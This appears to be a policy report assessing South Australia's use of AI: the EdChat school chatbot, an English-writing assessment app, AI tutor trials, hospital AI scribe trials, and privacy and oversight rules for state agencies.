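South Australia was the only Australian jurisdiction that did not ban AI in its schools, according to the South Australian Department for Education's *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025). In 2023 the department and Microsoft built EdChat, a chatbot that runs on the same model as ChatGPT. It sends no user information back to ChatGPT's server, and the department stores the data in Australia.

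A student can ask EdChat to explain a maths problem another way or to quiz her before a French test. It adapts its answers to her year level, and a filter blocks harmful content. If she types something that sets off the filter, the system may also notify her principal.

Nobody monitors EdChat conversations in real time. The South Australian Department for Education warns on its *EdChat* page that a school may not receive an alert sent outside school hours until the next school day. An alert about a self-harm message written on a Friday night might therefore not reach the principal until Monday. The department says EdChat isn't meant for wellbeing support, but a distressed teenager may use it for that anyway.

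All 30,000 or so staff in public schools and preschools have had access since late 2024, and about 40 per cent are active users, according to Martin Westwell, the department's chief executive, in *AI in education*. Secondary students started getting access in October 2025. Each school decides with its community whether and when to join, and 57 had joined by the time of the department's 2025 annual report.

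Teachers can limit how much students use AI. At one school, they mark tasks with traffic lights. A red light means students can't use AI, because the teacher needs to see how well they can write, and a green light means they can use it freely.

### What the EdChat trial found

The trial started in eight public high schools and later added eight more. An outside review covered its first year, from July 2023 to June 2024, when 9,766 students and 1,414 educators had access. That year, 41 per cent of the students and 36 per cent of the educators used EdChat at least once. Uptake was about the same in the city and the country but varied a lot between schools. Westwell attributed that variation to leadership and school culture.

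The South Australian Department for Education often cites the finding that 94 per cent of students' interactions were about school subjects. The appendix to its *EdChat* (2024) explains how the reviewers got this figure. They had a language model summarise each interaction and assign it to a subject, compared a sample with human labels, and checked about 500 interactions by hand. English was the most common subject at 23 per cent, followed by science at 20 and maths at 10. The reviewers accepted some errors and described the figures as "indicative only".

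Even if every label is right, the figure doesn't distinguish learning from cheating. A student who asks what a metaphor is and one who asks for a finished essay on *Macbeth* both count under English.

The reviewers also looked at how complex the students' questions were in a set of conversations about the Opium Wars. Just over a third of the interactions were complex, and all 14 students asked at least one complex question. Westwell thinks this challenges the idea that AI makes students passive. The result is hopeful, but the sample was very small, and nobody tested what the students remembered a week later.

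### How many hours did the English app save?

EdChat also includes an app for assessing the writing of students who are learning English. A teacher normally takes about half an hour to read a piece of a student's writing and place it on a scale called LEAP. Rebecca Weber, a teacher at Adelaide Botanic High School, worked out how EdChat could do this. The South Australian Department for Education tested her idea with about 50 schools, and the app now takes 52 seconds, according to the department's *AI tool saves teachers thousands of hours* (2025).

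By the end of the 2025 school year the app had assessed more than 58,000 writing samples. The January discussion paper put the saving at 29,206 hours of teachers' time, worth $1,722,318. The South Australian Department for Education's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the same number of samples and dollar figure, but 22,544 hours.

The higher figure works out to 30 minutes per sample, which leaves no time for a teacher to enter the writing into the app or read the result. The lower figure works out to about 23 minutes, which is more believable. Neither document explains its method. Meere was still using the higher figure in June, three months after the annual report.

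Both figures may also be too high because schools may have assessed more writing in 2025 once the app made it so easy. Teachers would not have marked those extra samples by hand, so the app saved no time on them. In 2024, before the app, teachers assessed 31,434 students. With one sample for each of those students and 23 minutes saved on each, the app, which was one teacher's idea, would still have saved about 12,000 hours.

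The discussion paper also reports that the app agreed with experienced teachers in over 95 per cent of cases. It doesn't give the number of samples checked or how often two teachers agree with each other, which is the fair comparison. At 95 per cent, the app and a teacher would disagree on about 2,900 of the 58,000 samples. The levels affect how schools share out funding and support, so a student whose English the app overrates could miss out on help.

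### Do AI tutors help students learn?

The premier is worried about students who can use ChatGPT but can't read, write or do arithmetic, and saving teachers' time doesn't address that. InDaily reported that he also feared they wouldn't learn to "communicate with one another".

Test results in the state's public schools have hardly changed since 2023. In NAPLAN, the national literacy and numeracy tests, 54 per cent of students reached the top two levels in reading in 2025, down from 56 per cent two years earlier. In numeracy, the figure was 51 per cent in both years. These results are a weak test of his worry, because students sat the 2025 tests before most of them could use EdChat, and the results don't show who was using ChatGPT at home.

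Randomised trials are better evidence, because chance decides who gets the tutor and the groups should otherwise be alike. Three such trials of AI tutors had mixed results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tested the company's own Gemini tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor added. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at university courses.

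| Trial | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Eight weeks of teacher-led use in Sierra Leone | Maths scores up by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues | Sections of the same course compared, across 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades down by 0.37 standard deviations |

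A standard deviation measures how widely students' results are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student down to about the 36th. Google DeepMind equates the gain to more than a year of typical progress.

How students used the tutors probably explains much of the difference. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions. In Tennessee, students seldom used the tutor, so the trial tested whether 12-year-olds would choose to talk to one more than whether it could teach them. The university students may have relied on the tutor for thinking they needed to do themselves. That would fit the premier's worry, though their grades could have dropped for other reasons.

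The settings and the outcomes measured also differ. A tutor should add more where students get little individual help, so a school in Adelaide might gain less than one in Sierra Leone. A maths test taken after eight weeks measures something different from a final grade in a university course.

EdChat looks most like the Tennessee case, since it is optional and 59 per cent of the students in the trial never used it. Giving more schools access is unlikely to improve learning much by itself. The Sierra Leone result is a reason to try lessons in which a teacher decides when and why students use the chatbot. But the stronger students gained most there, so the department would need to check that EdChat doesn't widen the gap between them and weaker students. It should also test students without the chatbot, because an essay written with EdChat doesn't show what a student can do alone.

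The department could run a randomised trial quite cheaply, because schools already register their interest and join in stages. It could draw lots to decide which of them start first, then compare the early starters with the rest in the next NAPLAN tests. A lottery wouldn't make schools wait longer, since some have to start later anyway, so it would avoid the problem Westwell raises when he argues that waiting for research would leave schools "constantly playing catch-up".

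In *Better Quality Education*, SA Labor also promises to add responsible use of AI to the curriculum, including critical thinking and how to spot misinformation. That could help students question what a chatbot tells them.

### AI scribes in hospitals

Both of the state's hospital trials are testing AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. When it launched the trials, the South Australian Government (2025) cited CSIRO figures showing that this kind of paperwork can take nearly 20 per cent of doctors' time. It also said that up to 40 per cent of Australian GPs already used such tools.

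The Central Adelaide health network uses an AI scribe built for the state's health system. Its trial began in August 2025 in emergency and urgent care, including at the Queen Elizabeth Hospital, and soon expanded after positive feedback, according to The Indian Sun's *AI scribes trialled in South Australian hospitals to ease admin burden* (2025). The Australian Institute for Machine Learning is a partner in the work. The Women's and Children's health network is testing a commercial product. Both trials require consent from patients or their families.

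Neither network appears to have published any measurements. Queensland, which is further ahead, has some:

- Metro South Health, a public health service there, reports that its scribe saves doctors an average of 59 minutes a day.
- The state's children's health service found that notes were of acceptable quality, scoring 36.7 out of 50 on average in a survey. It saved $16,903 on transcription but saw "no definite impact on overtime", according to Clinical Excellence Queensland's *Transforming healthcare at CHQ using AI-scribes*.

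These results are compatible, because doctors may spend the time they save on patients instead of going home earlier. More than 90 per cent of the patients who gave feedback to the children's service reported better interaction with their clinician.

The main danger is that an AI scribe invents something, such as an allergy the patient never mentioned. Lyrebird Health's *Peer reviewed findings and implementation lessons* reports that in one 16-week trial, 47 per cent of the clinicians who responded to a survey had seen invented content at least once. Only 43 per cent of clinicians responded, and those who had seen an error may have been more likely to do so. But Lyrebird sells scribes, so it has no reason to exaggerate the problem. The figure doesn't show how many notes contained errors or how many errors the doctors missed. Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves.

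A good trial would compare errors in the scribe's notes, after the doctor has checked them, with errors in notes that doctors write alone, and would count the time doctors spend on corrections. South Australia has the advantage of testing both a local product and a commercial one, but it can't learn which is better just by comparing the two networks' results, because doctors' conversations with adults in an emergency department are very different from those with children and their parents. Each network would have to try both products for the comparison to be fair.

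The two trials are due to finish three months and two months before the Commission's deadline, so a full evaluation could easily come too late for the commissioners to use. They should ask for the early data now. By December 2026 the Central Adelaide trial had been running for about 16 months, long enough to show whether doctors were saving time. Neither scribe diagnoses patients, so the commissioners will learn little from the trials about AI that reads scans or decides which patient a doctor sees first.

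### The rules for state agencies

South Australia's government lets public servants use ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot at work, and allows more sensitive material in Copilot than in the other two, Mina reported. The discussion paper mentions existing policies and guidelines on responsible use. But the Office for AI's *About our work* page describes policy and guidance for agencies as "being established", so the rules seem unfinished, though staff already use the tools.

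The state's main safeguard is its promise, in the discussion paper, to always involve a person in important decisions, especially when fairness, safety or ethics are at stake. The paper doesn't define an important decision, so placing a student on the LEAP scale might be treated as paperwork even though it affects the help she gets. The paper also doesn't specify how much the person has to do. A teacher who has just saved half an hour may only glance at the app's answer, which will usually be right.

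Privacy law is weaker for the state's agencies than for large businesses. South Australia has long relied on a cabinet instruction, first issued in 1989, instead of a privacy Act. The instruction sets out how agencies should collect, use and share personal information, but it doesn't give a patient the right to sue an agency that ignores it. The federal Privacy Act generally doesn't cover state agencies, so the new federal rules on automated decisions won't either. Private hospitals in Adelaide will have to mention such decisions in their privacy policies, but public hospitals won't unless the state requires it.

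There also seems to be no public list of the AI systems that state agencies use. Without one, a parent can't easily find out that software assessed her son's English, and a tenant can't tell whether a person or a program sorted his application. A list wouldn't cost much. It could show what each system does, what tests it passed, and which official is responsible for its mistakes and must be told about a breach like the one at Medicare.
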